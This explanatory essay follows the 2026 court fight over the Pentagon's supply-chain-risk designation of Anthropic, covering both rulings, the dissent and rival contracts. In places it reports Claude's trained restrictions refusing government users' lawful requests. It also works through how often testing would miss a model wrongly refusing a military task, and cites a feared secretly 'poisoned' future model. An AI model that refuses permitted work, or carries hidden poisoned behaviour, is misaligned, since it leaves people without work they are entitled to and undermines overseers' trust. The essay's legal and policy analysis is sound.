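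Both sides fear an unpredictable machine. A wrongful refusal is worse when there is less time to work around it. An officer with an hour to spare can do the task another way, but a ship's crew with 50 seconds before a missile arrives cannot. A person wrongly targeted may die in either case. Anthropic's position is therefore stronger for a weapon that picks its own targets on a slow mission, and the Pentagon's is stronger for anything that defends people under attack.

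A model's unreliability does not by itself explain why the supplier should set the limit. The Pentagon has its own tests and reviews, including those in Directive 3000.09, which could find that a model was not ready. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the department is not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic therefore needs a further reason, either that the Pentagon might use a model before it is ready or that a company may refuse such work whatever the tests find. It gave one when it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

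The argument from elected government also has a gap. A supplier that refuses to sell its product for a purpose does not stop the government from using another supplier's product instead, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The limit does bind the government for a while if Claude is already part of classified systems, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

### The ruling in San Francisco

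Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first statute, section 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that Congress was aiming at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component, not at a company openly insisting on its contract terms.

She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memorandum, arguing mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself. To alter it, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it.

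The government's lawyers then changed their argument, saying the real concern was a future version of Claude that Anthropic might secretly "poison". Judge Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could do this, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind.

Several procedural faults also counted against the Pentagon. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he had only asserted that there were none. Pentagon regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

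Judge Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk rose as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She thought Michael's email of 4 March made little sense if he believed he was dealing with a saboteur. At the 30 July hearing, which Parloff covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the two sides had argued over whether the case was about speech at all. The government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

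There is strong evidence of retaliation, but also some evidence against it. In the same memorandum, Michael also wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms of service. The government had to show that it *would* have taken the same steps without the public criticism. That is hard to believe of Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which his own lawyers admitted had no basis in law, but easier to believe of a decision to remove Claude from military systems.

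Her ruling left the Pentagon free to do that by ordinary means, but it blocked the ban on commercial dealings, the designation under section 3252 and the agencies' enforcement of Trump's order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Why the Washington court called training "manipulation"

Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The dispute ended up in two courts because a company contesting an exclusion under that law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

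On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. The injunction Judge Lin had issued in March stayed in force because it concerned the other statute. The Congressional Research Service wrote incorrectly that the April decision had undone it.

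The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Anthropic's later petition describe it, the reasoning on the statute runs as follows:

1. The 2018 law applies to "any person" who might sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it.
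2. To manipulate something can simply mean to "arrange, operate, or control" it.
3. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain tasks, and so controls how Claude operates.
4. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" do not make bad motive a condition for the whole list. The definition uses "manipulate" twice, and the word does not always imply bad intent.
5. Training a model to refuse is therefore covered, whatever the reason for it.

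Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to the conservative outlet RedState, which quotes his opinion at length. He added that manipulation in this sense was a "certainty", not just a risk, because the company does it deliberately.

The limits on the two disputed uses were in the contract, and the majority linked them to training by considering what Anthropic might do in future. Since Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", Katsas wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also relied on past refusals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more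 than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

Whether this worry is reasonable depends heavily on what tests can find. Suppose a future model wrongly refuses one lawful military task in 10,000. If the Pentagon tested it on 3,000 such tasks before installing it, the chance of seeing no refusals would be about 74% (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Judge Lin was therefore a little too confident in the testing. But the same calculation applies to any company's model, since they all train their models to decline some requests. This is a much stronger reason to be careful with language models in critical systems than to single out one supplier.

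### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" far too broadly. In her view, the surrounding words show that Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, such as sabotage by a foreign adversary, and not an American company openly building known restrictions into its own product. She warned that a contractor would now have to give in to the secretary or risk being labelled "a national security threat".

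Lawyers often interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific ones before it. A courtroom sign that bans "knives, guns and other items" does not ban umbrellas. The list gives the majority's reading some support, because a person can extract data without malice. But if "manipulate" means only "arrange" or "control", every engineer manipulates every product. A missile maker that fitted a lock to prevent launches at marked hospitals would be manipulating the missile, and Congress would have had little need to mention sabotage separately.

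The majority could reply that the definition is only the first requirement. The secretary must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Those requirements protect suppliers only as far as courts examine the secretary's findings, and this court largely deferred to Hegseth. Katsas wrote that weighing a model that shuts down unexpectedly against one that picks the wrong targets is a task for the president and the secretary.

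The two rulings can stand together on the statutes, because the laws differ.

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | The 2018 act (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list of conduct | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Is bad motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No, according to the majority |
| Does open training to refuse count? | No | Yes |
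| Result | Judge Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld it, 2–1 |

Michael's friendly email of 4 March also matters less under the second law. It undermines the claim that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a saboteur, but the majority read that law as not requiring Hegseth to believe Anthropic was one.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on speech. Judge Lin concluded that public criticism had provoked the punishment, while the majority in Washington concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential. But only Judge Lin had to rule on the ban covering every federal agency and the ban on commercial dealings, which went furthest beyond anything a contract dispute could explain.

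### What other companies accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. According to the commentator thezvi, in *AI #158*, the Pentagon let OpenAI choose its own "safety stack", meaning its trained refusals and filters, let it refuse requests, and made concessions on surveillance. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's written ban on a lawful use, but if his account is right, it would accept a model trained to refuse.

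Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*.

Google also signed a contract. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reports Andreas Kirsch's criticism that the wording is loose enough for the Pentagon to do whatever it wants, and that a protest letter from 600 employees did not change the outcome. These accounts of the two contracts come from commentators and a competitor, so the terms may be stricter or looser than described. Even less is known about xAI's contract. Hegseth said on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns,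 but this is the Pentagon's description of those suppliers.

The Washington ruling has an odd consequence if thezvi has OpenAI's terms right. A company that trains its model to refuse some requests controls how the model operates, so by the majority's definition OpenAI manipulates its models just as Anthropic does. Hegseth could presumably designate OpenAI too if he found the other conditions met. The companies differ in whether he trusts them, and Anthropic lost his trust by refusing a contract term.

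### The case since September

Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's systems. Defence contractors may use Claude for other customers but not in their work for the department, and civilian agencies may buy it. Michael wrote that "warfighters will sleep better" after the ruling. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

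On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says that the majority extended a law against hostile foreign actors to every government contractor and ignored plain evidence of retaliation. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice the statute requires. The majority had treated the procedural faults as harmless, reasoning that hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

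The government urged the court on 18 November to deny a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the majority's definition applies to every company that trains a model to decline some tasks. The court has not announced whether it will rehear the case.
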